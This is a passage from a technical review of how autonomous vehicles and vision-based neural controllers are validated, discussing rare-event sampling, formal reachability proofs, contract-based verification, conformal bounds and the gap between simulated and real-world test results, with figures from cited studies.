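These figures exclude the computation used to train the traffic, which ran on a cluster with 500 processor cores. However, a developer can reuse the trained traffic to test several releases. When Feng and colleagues tested a second driving model in the same highway traffic, without retraining the traffic, the speed-up was still about a thousandfold. A very different car might fail in situations that the traffic was not trained to produce, and the speed-up would then be smaller.

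The last two rows come from mixed-reality tests in Michigan. A real Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware drove among virtual cars on an empty 4 km highway loop and in Mcity, a purpose-built test town. For 156 runs to give such a precise result, at least about one in six must have ended in a virtual collision. Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) gives the saving as a factor of one thousand in its headline and as 99.99%, a factor of ten thousand, in its text. Both figures are within the table's range.

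The speed-ups make the two track results look more impressive than they are. The Lincoln received the positions of the virtual cars by radio, so the tests did not check whether its cameras and laser scanner could detect other traffic. Feng and colleagues replaced their detailed traffic model with a simplified one, because the detailed one would still have required around 10,000 laps. The tests therefore show that the method can run on a physical car, but they do not measure how often that car would crash among real drivers.

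### Later tests of driving software

The Michigan group later built a complete test around the method. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran a newer version of Autoware for about 3,500 laps of a simulated Mcity and estimated one crash every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers.

They first checked the traffic model against police records. With no automated car on the road, the simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan, and the mix of crash types was similar. This is a much better check than most traffic simulators get, but it doesn't establish that the simulated drivers respond to an automated car as people would.

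A rate of one crash every 330 miles is also easy to measure with plain Monte Carlo, which would get within 30% of the true rate in about 10,000 simulated miles. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well the method works on a car about as safe as a human driver. It was more useful for finding faults, including one in which Autoware planned a new path around a car that was edging into a roundabout, and then got stuck there. This fault appeared only when the two cars were in particular positions, and the developers fixed it after Liu and colleagues reported it.

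In *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, Waymo researchers Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024) base p(x) on recorded driving instead of a traffic model, giving equal probability to each drive in a large collection of short recordings. As in Bayesian optimisation, a statistical model predicts the software's score on every recording. The program then simulates the recordings that should most reduce uncertainty about the overall failure rate, which tend to resemble many others but differ from any tested so far. It can run some of them in a simulator that needs less computation.

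On 44,911 recordings, this method found ten times as many problems as plain Monte Carlo or ordinary importance sampling. The variance of its estimate was one-fifteenth that of plain Monte Carlo, which would have needed about 15 times as many runs to match it. But an event that appears in none of the recordings has a probability of zero in such a test. An event that occurs in one drive in 15,000 has about a 5% chance of being absent from all 44,911.

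### A network that looks for runways

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during an automatic landing. A failure was an image in which the network missed the runway. The flight simulator X-Plane generated the images, and the tests varied the angle of descent and the distance to the runway. In p(x), the angle followed a normal distribution around 3° with a spread of 0.5°, and short distances were more likely than long ones.

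This method also fits a statistical model and uses it to choose three new tests in each round. The first is where the model's predictions are most uncertain, the second is on the predicted boundary between success and failure, and the third is in a region where the model predicts failures that are likely in operation. All three choices are weighted towards conditions that are common in real landings, though the weighting for the first two weakens as testing continues. At the end, the model predicts success or failure at each point of a fine grid, and the method estimates the failure probability as the share of p(x) at the points where the model predicts failure.

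Moss and colleagues tested each part of their method on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions and a known answer. With 90 runs, the full method was off by 3.6% on average. Testing only near the boundary gave an error of 94%, because the search kept refining its estimate of the boundary of the first region it found.

On the runway network, 999 runs produced 571 failures, where random sampling would have produced about six. The estimated failure probability settled at 5.8 in 1,000 after about 400 runs. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 17,000 runs for a 10% error. Needing fewer runs matters when each image is slow to produce, but the reduction is much smaller than for rare crashes.

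The estimated failure probability is the chance of missing the runway in one image, and a landing system that processes many images may recover from a single miss. The final calculation also relies on the statistical model's predictions at the grid points, so importance weights cannot correct the model's mistakes. A grid of 250,000 points covers two quantities well, but adding time of day, weather and the choice of airport would make the grid impractical.

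Moss and colleagues reported in 2023 that their method was supplementing the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft by the US Federal Aviation Administration. The aircraft's developer, Xwing, funded the work and employed two of the four authors. A developer can submit such an estimate alongside the usual evidence without the regulator accepting it as proof of safety, so the report shows only that a company found the method useful in an application.

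### Unbiased with respect to what

Papers on importance sampling often call their estimates unbiased. Feng and colleagues define this to mean that their accelerated tests have the same expected result as tests in their own traffic model. An unbiased estimate can therefore still be badly wrong for real roads if drivers there brake later or change lanes more abruptly than the modelled ones.

The braking example shows how large this error can be. If the true spread of the detection delay is 0.09 s instead of 0.07 s, the failure probability is about 5.2 in 10,000, which is 42 times higher than with 0.07 s. If a tester assumed 0.07 s, running more simulations, even 480 million, would not correct the estimate.

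The spread is hard to measure precisely enough. If 100 measured delays have a spread of 0.07 s, the true spread could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.08 s. The failure probability is about 4 in 10 million at 0.06 s and 1.1 in 10,000 at 0.08 s, a difference of a factor of 260. The 10% error from the simulation is small by comparison.

More measurements would narrow the range, but only if the delays follow a normal distribution all the way out to 0.595 s. A hundred delays between 0.1 and 0.5 s provide almost no evidence about whether they do. If one pedestrian in a thousand wears a coat that the network cannot detect, the true failure probability is at least 1 in 1,000, and a normal distribution fitted to the delays for the other 999 would not show this.

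Traffic models have many more assumptions than this. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) criticises rare-event methods for commonly relying on simplified probability models, which can make the simulated interactions less realistic. Moss and colleagues similarly note that their runway result depends heavily on the assumed angles and distances, and suggest learning these from flight records.

With importance sampling, testers can check how much an estimate depends on p(x) without running new simulations. They reuse the existing runs and recalculate their weights for a different p(x). In the braking example, the 480 runs centred on the threshold also give the failure probability for a spread of 0.09 s, with an error of about 8%. A report could then list the estimate for each plausible spread instead of a single figure. This works only if the original samples cover the failures that matter under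 the new distribution.

DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* says that any such guarantee depends on the operating distribution, the accuracy of the simulator and the statistical conditions of the method. DNV is an assurance company, and its researcher worked on the upper limit described earlier. It argues that conditional evidence is still valuable when the conditions are explicit, because others can then challenge them. That is fair, but people can easily quote a figure such as "below 1 in 100,000" without its conditions.

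### When to stop testing

Many developers test a list of difficult scenarios and stop when they have covered enough of them. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, object that coverage does not translate into a level of risk. Coverage also depends on arbitrary choices. For example, dividing speeds into steps of 5 m/s instead of 1 m/s lets a tester reach 100% coverage much sooner without making the car any safer.

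One proposal is to decide when to stop testing based on residual risk, the chance that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from real operation. The tester chooses an acceptable risk and a confidence level, and stops when the upper confidence limit on the residual risk falls below the acceptable risk. If no failures occur, the calculation is the same as for failure-free miles, and showing at 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 random scenarios.

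A list of scenarios can also yield a risk estimate if the tester knows how common each kind is. The total is

P = Σ Pᵢ × (share of operation in scenario i),

where Pᵢ is the failure probability within scenario i. If the car fails in 2% of encounters at dusk and 0.01% of all others, and 5% of encounters happen at dusk, P is about 1.1 in 1,000. Without the shares, the two failure rates cannot be combined. Within each scenario, the tester still has to sample as in real operation or correct with weights.

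Finding bugs is a different aim, and difficult scenarios seem better suited to it. Zhao and colleagues show that this is not always so. They compare scenario-based testing with mile-based testing, in which situations turn up as often as they do on the road. In their model, the software has one bug, which causes a failure with probability P, and the developers remove it completely if a test reveals it. After t random tests, the expected remaining risk is

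P × (1 − P)ᵗ.

With scenario-based testing, it is P multiplied by the chance that every scenario's tests miss the bug.

Suppose the bug causes one failure in 10,000 encounters, all of them at dusk, and the developers can run 10,000 tests. Mile-based testing has a 63% chance of finding the bug. Scenario-based testing divides the tests equally among 100 scenarios, so 100 tests cover dusk.

| Share of encounters at dusk | Failures within dusk | Mile-based testing finds the bug | Scenario-based testing finds the bug |
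|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 0.05% | 63% | 5% |

Scenario-based testing is much better when the dangerous situation is rare, because it tests that situation far more often than it occurs on the road. When the situation is common and only a small part of it is dangerous, the tests in most of the 100 scenarios are wasted. A developer who knew where the bug was could allocate the tests better, but would have less need to search for it.

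The number of bugs found is a poor measure of progress. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure once every 5,000 years on average. Fixing a hundred such faults could improve safety less than fixing one that appears every five years. Mile-based testing tends to find the more frequent faults first.

Their model is deliberately simple, whereas real software has many bugs and a repair can introduce new ones. The conclusion still holds, because one counterexample in each direction is enough to refute a general rule. This conclusion supports using both kinds of test, as Liu and colleagues did with Autoware. Besides the random laps, they ran 14 fixed scenarios, and the software passed six. It stopped for the pedestrian in all 50 tests at a crosswalk but hit the pedestrian in 26 of 33 tests without one. In one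 of those, the car braked too late and too gently even though the pedestrian was 14.7 m away, which they rated as low risk.

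## Combining simulation with formal proof

Simulated runs test only the cases that someone ran, while a proof covers every case in a set. In the braking example, suppose the detection delay can be anything up to 0.5 s and the brakes can slow the car by anything from 6.5 to 7.5 m/s². The stopping distance is longest with the longest delay and the weakest braking, so it never exceeds

15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 6.5) = 24.81 m,

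and the car always stops before it reaches the pedestrian 25 m away. The argument needs no p(x), because it holds however often each delay occurs.

This proof is short because a longer delay always makes the outcome worse and stronger braking always makes it better, so it only has to cover the two ends of each range. That is not enough for a neural network, whose output can rise and fall many times as its input changes.

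### Following a set of states

Reachability analysis calculates which states a system could be in at each moment. It starts from a set of states, such as every distance from 8 to 12 m, and repeats three steps:

1. Find limits on everything the network could output for any state in the set.
2. Use the equations of motion to find every state that those outputs could lead to.
3. Check whether the new set contains an unsafe state.

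For the first step, the simplest method calculates the range of possible outputs for one neuron at a time. A typical neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. If input a lies between 1 and 3, and input b between 0 and 2, then 2a − b lies between 0 and 6. The program calculates these ranges for the whole first layer, uses them as inputs to the next layer and continues to the network's output.

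The calculated range can be too wide but never too narrow. If the final set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe from every starting state. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the real system might never reach that state. Exact ranges would avoid this, but Tran and Xiang note that checking even simple properties of a network exactly is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

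### Why the bounds widen

Suppose a car approaches a stationary pedestrian, and once a second a small neural network sets its speed to half the remaining distance d, using v = max(0, 0.5d). The distance halves every second, so the car never reaches the pedestrian, but interval calculations give a different result.

| Time | True distances | Calculated from one interval | Calculated from four equal pieces |
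|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 to 12 m | 8 to 12 m | 8 to 12 m |
| 1 s | 4 to 6 m | 2 to 8 m | 3.5 to 6.5 m |
| 2 s | 2 to 3 m | −2 to 7 m | 1 to 4 m |

At the start, the speed lies between 4 and 6 m/s. The program calculates the smallest possible distance after one second by subtracting 6 m from 8 m. But a car that starts 8 m away drives at 4 m/s, and only one that starts 12 m away drives at 6 m/s. Because the program does not keep track of how speed depends on distance, its range after two seconds includes a collision that cannot happen.

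Splitting the starting interval into four pieces keeps the range positive for two seconds, but not for three. More pieces would help, but the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of variables. For a drone with 12 state variables, halving every range once gives 4,096 pieces.

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, instead analyse the network and the physics together. In the example, substituting the speed into the equation of motion gives a new distance of exactly 0.5d, which removes the widening. They also join several time steps into one large network, so the program simplifies the set less often.

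### What the tools can handle

The ARCH-COMP competition also has a category for this kind of tool. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 problems (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). In one problem, a car follows 79 to 100 m behind another, which suddenly brakes. All four tools proved that a network with five layers of 20 neurons keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds, each in at most 3.2 seconds of computing time.

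No network in the competition had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The problems covered at most 40 seconds of operation, and no tool solved the 40-second one, in which one spacecraft approaches another to dock. Simulated runs looked stable, but the calculated set of reachable states "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to the problem's safety rule, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on distance. One tool verified a five-second drone flight in 33 seconds, another took almost an hour, and a third could not verify it.

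Formal analysis can handle much larger networks when there is no feedback loop. Tran and Xiang mention an analysis of image classifiers with tens to hundreds of millions of parameters. In a closed loop, each step of the analysis starts from the widened result of the previous step.

How developers train a network also affects how long it takes to verify. For a robot that must avoid an obstacle, one tool took 412 seconds to verify a normally trained controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of inputs instead of single points.

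### Replacing the camera

The networks in the competition take at most 12 numbers as input, such as positions and speeds. The method fails at its first step when the input comes from a camera, because nobody can write a formula for the set of images that the camera might produce. Cai and colleagues give the example of "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead", which vary with the look of the car, the weather and everything else on the road.

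Engineers can prove that the network tolerates any small change to the pixels of one recorded image, but the proof does not cover changes such as different lighting or skid marks. They can also derive the image from geometry. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) notes that this works well for runways and lane markings but poorly in less orderly places.

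In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a second neural network. They worked on TaxiNet, an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a runway, using a small version that reads images of only 8 by 16 pixels. They trained a generative adversarial network on 10,000 images from the X-Plane simulator. In such a network, a generator learns to make realistic images by competing with another network that is trained to distinguish its images from the simulator's.

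The generator takes four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading, and two that account for other differences between images, such as whether a centreline dash is visible. Katz and colleagues connected its output to TaxiNet's input. The combined network maps the four numbers to a steering angle, so the usual tools can analyse it.

They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they calculated the smallest and largest steering angle over every state in the cell and every permitted value of the extra numbers. They then used the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could enter next. They proved that an aircraft that starts on the runway with a reasonably small heading error stays on it. They also proved that an aircraft starting within 10° of straight ahead reaches a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds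 and stays there. The analysis could not rule out that an aircraft starting near the edge with its nose pointing outwards would leave the runway.

The proof assumes that the camera produces only images that the generator can produce. To test this assumption, Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image was from the nearest image the generator could make. This check cannot detect conditions missing from the training images, which came from one 200-metre stretch of runway. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. The proof therefore does not cover the dim light, the aircraft's shadow or the runway crossing that caused failures in the tests by Fremont and colleagues.

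### Braking from camera images

Researchers have since extended the method to a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle, using 32-by-32-pixel images from CARLA. They divide the range of starting distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. Cai and colleagues left 38% of the cells undecided in the greyscale version. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) decided all 10,000 in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on high-end graphics processors.

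Most of the failures would happen whatever the network did. The simulated car can brake at no more than 7.93 m/s², so even immediate full braking would be too late in about 32% of the starting states. The failing cells make up 35% of the starting states.

The complete result also relies on a poor imitation of the camera. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the greyscale generator scored only 0.449 against CARLA's own images because it lost the structure of the scene, although it got the average brightness right. Akinwande and colleagues built a better generator for colour images, which scored 0.823. Its extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting, so a proof covers a stated range of conditions instead of numbers with no physical meaning. They have used it to decide just over 80% of the cells so far. They state that no formal guarantee connects either generator to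 a real camera.

### Dividing a system into contracts

Engineers can prove the parts of a system that are amenable to formal proof and test the rest. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this, built on the scenario language Scenic. The user divides the system into components and gives each one a contract consisting of an assumption and a guarantee. For example, a radar's contract might guarantee an accurate distance to the vehicle ahead, assuming that vehicle is wide enough to detect.

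The main example is a car that must never come within 5 m of the car in front. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser sensor and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings.

| Component | Contract | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Within 0.1 m if the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide | Assumed from the manufacturer |
| Laser sensor | Within 0.1 m if the air is clear | Assumed from the manufacturer |
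| Median filter | Outputs the middle reading | Proved |
| All sensors together, in other conditions | Within 0.1 m | Simulated |
| Speedometer | Correct speed | Assumed |
| Safety filter | Full braking whenever the measured distance is too short | Proved |
| Brakes | Full braking removes 0.9 m/s per time step until the car stops | Assumed, with at least 99% probability |

If two of three readings are within 0.1 m of the truth, the middle one must be too, whatever the third is. In clear air behind a wide car, perception is therefore accurate even if the camera is badly wrong. These conditions cover 35% of the simulated situations, so the tool runs all its tests on the other 65%.

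The proofs are in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Vin and colleagues wrote the car's proofs by hand, which took considerable time. For a second example, a drone, the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote them in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the statement to be proved, and Lean would reject the proof if the AI made a mistake in it.

### From separate evidence to one number

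If one contract holds with probability at least p₁ and another with at least p₂, both hold together with probability at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1.

This allows for the worst case, in which the two never fail in the same run. The tool also multiplies the confidence levels, on the assumption that the pieces of evidence are independent.

To combine proof and testing for the sensors, ScenicProver draws situations at random. If a situation meets the manufacturers' conditions, the proof already covers it, so the tool counts a pass without running the simulation. Otherwise it simulates the situation. After eight hours it had 5,322 passes and 197 failures, which gives a success rate of at least 95.59% at 99.9% confidence. Adding the 99% for the brakes and subtracting 100% gives 94.59% for the whole car, at 99.8% confidence. When Vin and colleagues simulated the sensors in all conditions for the same eight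 hours, they reached only 91.55%.

The published counts are not quite consistent, however. In the situations that needed testing, 5.4% of runs failed. If the other 35% of situations never produce a failure, testing all situations should give a failure rate of about 3.5%, but it gave 6.1%. The gap is far too large to be due to chance. Either the two experiments drew their situations differently, or the simulated sensors were sometimes less accurate than the proof assumes. In the second case, the 94.59% figure would be too high.

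In the drone example, a drone flies along a wall in wind and must stay at least 1 m from the wall and the floor. Proofs and assumptions covered 53% of situations. Eight hours of simulation produced no failures with or without them, but including them raised the guarantee from 99.61% to 99.81%. This increase matches the formula for failure-free miles, because the proven situations roughly doubled the number of passes, from 1,752 to 3,718.

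Contracts also help with software updates. If a developer retrains the camera network, only the perception tests need repeating, because the proof about the safety filter still holds. But neither example contains a real camera network. The car's camera reading is the true distance plus a little random noise, so it could never miss someone in a dark coat. Vin and colleagues describe both examples as simplified and leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

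### Guarantees from a sample of runs

ScenicProver's tests bound how often a requirement fails. Conformal prediction instead bounds a measured quantity, such as a detection delay, without assuming anything about the shape of its distribution.

Suppose a tester simulates 99 encounters and sorts the detection delays. If the next encounter comes from the same source, its delay is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no longer than the 95th shortest delay. With n runs and a permitted error rate α, the limit is the k-th smallest value, where

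k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

If the 95th delay is 0.41 s, then by the stopping formula the car stops at least 2.78 m short of the pedestrian with at least 95% probability. The proof covers everything within the limit that the sample places on the network's behaviour.

The method is far less fragile than fitting a normal distribution to the delays, but it needs many runs to cover rare events, with at least 9,999 for a 99.99% guarantee. The guaranteed percentage is also an average over possible samples, so with 99 runs the true share of encounters within the limit could easily be 91% or 98%.

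The main assumption is that the old runs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but consecutive images from one run do not, so a tester should record a single value per run, such as its largest error. Feedback can also break the assumption, because a new controller takes the car to different positions, where the camera may make errors that the old runs never showed. Moving from a simulator to a road can cause the same problem.

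A 95% guarantee can also hold while the network misses every pedestrian in a dark coat, provided such pedestrians make up less than 5% of encounters. In their 2026 research agenda, Zheng and colleagues point to conformal limits that depend on the state of the system. These could allow larger errors at long range, but they help with pedestrians in dark coats only if the state includes coat color.

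### What simulation contributes to a proof

Trying to prove a false statement wastes a lot of computing time, so verification tools often simulate first. CORA, one of the tools in the competition, starts with random runs. If a run breaks the requirement, CORA recalculates it with guaranteed bounds, because ordinary simulation contains small numerical errors. In the braking study by Akinwande and colleagues, random sampling found most of the failures and took the least computation of any part of the procedure.

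A single simulated run can be used to prove that similar runs are also safe. In the braking example, a delay of 0.5 s leaves a margin of 1.43 m, and each extra second of delay adds 15 m to the stopping distance, so the car is safe for every delay up to 0.595 s. Tran and Xiang describe methods that do this for neural networks by calculating how much the output can change within a small cell of inputs around each simulated input. The cells have to be tiny wherever the output changes abruptly.

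Simulation can also supply a simpler model to analyse. Zheng and colleagues, in a 2024 paper on testing, propose an algorithm that learns a small model of a system by running a simulator on chosen cases. Sayom and Garcia checked their reduced drone model by comparing its verdicts with those of the full model. A proof about such a model would be no more reliable than that comparison, which is only a test.

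### How much a proof about a model is worth

The argument for requiring proof is that tests can miss a failure between two passing cases. Tran and Xiang call for methods "beyond testing" because slight changes to an input can make a network behave wrongly. Running more tests reduces the risk of missing such a failure but doesn't eliminate it.

The opposing argument is that a proof holds only for the equations someone wrote down. In the competition, for example, three tools proved that a network updating its command every 0.05 s keeps a pendulum within its limits. The fourth tool, which can only model a network that reacts continuously, found a violation. The 0.05 s difference in timing was enough to change the result, though each result is correct for its own model.

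Whether proof is better than testing depends on the part of the system. The safety filter in ScenicProver is a short piece of code with an exact meaning, so a proof about it applies to the real software and is clearly better than a million tests. A proof that uses a generative model of the camera depends on how accurate that model is, much as a simulated test depends on the simulator. The proof rules out hidden failures within the model, but a test in a more realistic simulator may well reveal more about the real car.

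Requiring a proof for the whole system could also make the system worse, because developers would have a good reason to choose a less accurate network that is easier to verify. Akinwande and colleagues compared networks that estimate the distance to the obstacle. The largest was wrong by 0.17 m on average, and they could prove only 10 cells safe with it in about ten hours of computing. A smaller network of a different type was wrong by 0.38 m, and they proved 120 cells safe with it.

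## Whether simulated results hold on the physical system

Failure rates from a simulator and proofs about a model describe the simulated car. The physical car may behave differently, and engineers call this difference the reality gap. When a test passes or fails narrowly, a small gap can reverse the result.

### Where the gap comes from

Simulated camera images lack some of the glare, blur and noise of real ones, and simulated laser scans may contain fewer points. The physical car's tyres and brakes behave differently from those in the vehicle model, and its computer may take longer to produce a command than it does in simulation. People near the car may react to it in ways the traffic model does not reproduce. The car can also encounter a situation that nobody simulated.

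Small simulation errors can add up. In the braking example, the simulated car detects the pedestrian after 0.4 s, brakes at 7 m/s² and stops 2.9 m short. Suppose the real camera image adds 0.05 s to the detection time, the onboard computer adds 0.1 s, and the real brakes manage only 6.5 m/s². With any one of these errors, the car would still stop at least 1.4 m short. With all three, it needs 25.6 m to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 2.7 m/s. An engineer who checked the camera, the computer and the brakes separately could have judged each error harmless.

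Engineers can measure most of these errors by running the same test in the simulator and on the physical system. They cannot do this for a situation nobody modelled, because they have no simulated run to compare with the real one.

### False alarms and missed failures

A simulation can show a failure that does not happen on the physical system, or miss one that does. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, calls the first error a false alarm and the second false confidence. Zhao and colleagues argue that false alarms may be tolerable, but missed hazards are catastrophic.

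False alarms can also do harm. Engineers who change the software to prevent a crash that happens only in the simulator may make the real car worse, for example by making it brake hard for harmless objects. They may also come to doubt the simulator's results even when they are correct.

A single agreement rate does not distinguish missed failures from false alarms. Suppose a car would fail 20 of 1,000 scenarios on the road. If the car passes all 1,000 in a simulator, the simulator agrees with the road 98% of the time but is useless for finding failures. A simulator that reproduces all 20 failures and adds 60 false alarms agrees only 94% of the time, but it is much more useful for safety.

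### A dummy pedestrian on a test track

An early study, *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020), measured both errors with a full-size car, a Lincoln running Baidu's open-source driving system, Apollo. The team built a detailed copy of a test site in Concord, California, in a simulator. In the test, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The team varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping, and how long they paused. A run was unsafe if the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of the car's centre, which is about 0.4 m from its front bumper or 1.5 m from its side.

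About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. The team chose seven tests to repeat on the track with a dummy on a motorised platform. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs.

| Result in simulation | Tests chosen | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Passed, but close to failing tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Passed, with other passes all around | 2 | 5 | 0 |

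In one of the unsafe runs, the car hit the dummy. It braked at first, then kept inching forward while the dummy stood still. Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second.

The simulator also missed a hazard. In one test, the simulated car stayed 5.85 m from the pedestrian, but the real car came within 1.94 m in one of three runs. In the other two runs, it stayed 5.73 m and 6.36 m away, close to the simulated result, so testers who did only one track run could easily have concluded that the simulator was accurate.

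If the runs were independent, a difference as large as 5 of 8 against 1 of 15 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The simulator was therefore useful for choosing what to test on the track, but it was much worse at predicting a single run. In five track runs of the same test, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m.

Some of this variation came from the track equipment, because a person had to start the platform by hand when a countdown ended. To remove this effect, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs five times each, using the actual timings from the track. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which reflects the worst mismatch in either position or time. A path that is 1 m off at one point has a distance of 1, and so does one that runs a second late throughout.

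The real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 on this scale, while repeated simulations of the same run differed by 1 to 4. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly.

If the Skorokhod distance between the simulated and real paths were small, a guarantee from simulation would also hold on the track. Roughly, if the paths never differ by more than 1 m, a car that passes a test with a 2 m margin in simulation also passes it in reality. None of the seven chosen tests passed by more than 3.45 m in simulation, so differences of 5 or more are too large for a guarantee to carry over.

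In four of the six unsafe runs, the problem came from the planning software rather than the sensors. The software switched back and forth between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. That version of Apollo dates from January 2019, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how current cars perform.

### One small car tested in four ways

The track study could not separate the effects of unrealistic sensor data from those of unrealistic movement. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) separated them using a small car on indoor tracks. It compared fully real runs with software-in-the-loop tests, vehicle-in-the-loop tests in which the real car received only simulated sensor data, and mixed-reality tests that added simulated objects to the car's real sensor data.

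The tests used two driving programs. One was a neural network that steered directly from camera images, trained on nearly 180,000 images based on 50 real laps of one room. The other used a depth sensor and hand-written rules to find obstacles and plan a path around them. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the track.

| Program and course | Software-in-the-loop failures | Vehicle-in-the-loop failures | Mixed-reality failures | Real failures |
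|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each program, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, obstacle on a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth-sensor program, obstacle on a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth-sensor program, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

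In the familiar room, the camera network failed every simulated run on the harder course but passed every real one. In the unfamiliar room, the same network passed every simulated run but failed every real one. A tester therefore could not correct the results by assuming the simulator was always too strict or always too lenient.

Unrealistic images probably explain both errors. The network had learned from real images, and the simulated ones looked very different, scoring only about 0.2 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the simulator's unchanging visuals hid the differences that confused the network in the real unfamiliar room.

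The researchers could test the cause directly for the depth-sensor program by giving it the true positions of the obstacles. It then completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones, and the average difference between real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m. The program could plan a safe path, but the real sensor detected obstacles near the bend too late, and the simulated sensor did not reproduce this delay.

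Simulated results carried over well to the real car when obstacles were easy to detect and the car had time to react, but not when the camera network received unfamiliar images or an obstacle appeared late. Using the real car's movement helped much less than using real sensor data. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing produced two failures of the depth-sensor program, but at a different obstacle from the real-world failures.

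In separate measurements of movement, the simulated car turned left in a circle whose radius was 45% too small, while its error for right turns was 14%. Its braking distance was about 12% too short. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing removed nearly all of the steering error, as expected, because the same real car was driving. Likewise, mixed-reality images scored above 0.8 for similarity largely because most of each image was real. These two results are therefore less informative than the agreement on failures.

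Mixed reality also introduces errors. With two obstacles side by side, the overlap between the virtual and real obstacles in the image fell from 75% at a distance of 40 cm to 29% at 160 cm. A full-size car has to detect pedestrians at much greater distances, where a small alignment error could put a virtual person in the wrong lane.

The experiment had only three to eight runs in each condition, and a better simulator would probably have produced more realistic images. Lambertenghi and colleagues expect similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators, though not necessarily to the same degree. Even so, the results are good evidence that sensor errors can reverse a test result in either direction.

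### What researchers measure and what they leave out

Few studies trace an error from the sensor to the test result. In their 2026 survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues grouped the 235 studies by what each measured, and a study could fall into more than one category.

| What the study compared or measured | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or the objects detected in it | 107 |
| Driving behaviour, such as speed or path | 96 |
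| Vehicle movement, such as acceleration or steering | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as crashes or near misses | 34 |

Only 61 studies measured more than one of these, and three measured all four. Measuring only images can show that a simulator has become more realistic, but not that its test results have become more reliable.

Only two of the studies that tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality modelled computing delays. Seven studies included errors in the car's estimate of its own position among their targets, but none made these errors its main subject.

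Seventy-six studies used full-size vehicles, nine used small vehicles or robots, and 91 reported no physical equipment. Many of those 91 compared simulated data with existing recordings, which is a reasonable way to check a sensor model but not closed-loop driving. Sixteen studies did not evaluate their results in any substantial way.

The field also lacks shared data. Of the 235 studies, 188 released no code, data or other material. The survey recommends public collections of paired simulated and physical tests that report both kinds of error and separate routine cases from cases near the pass/fail line. Companies may already have such collections, but the survey covers only peer-reviewed publications.

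### Making the simulator more accurate

Calibration means adjusting a simulator until it matches physical measurements, such as the real car's braking on a test track.

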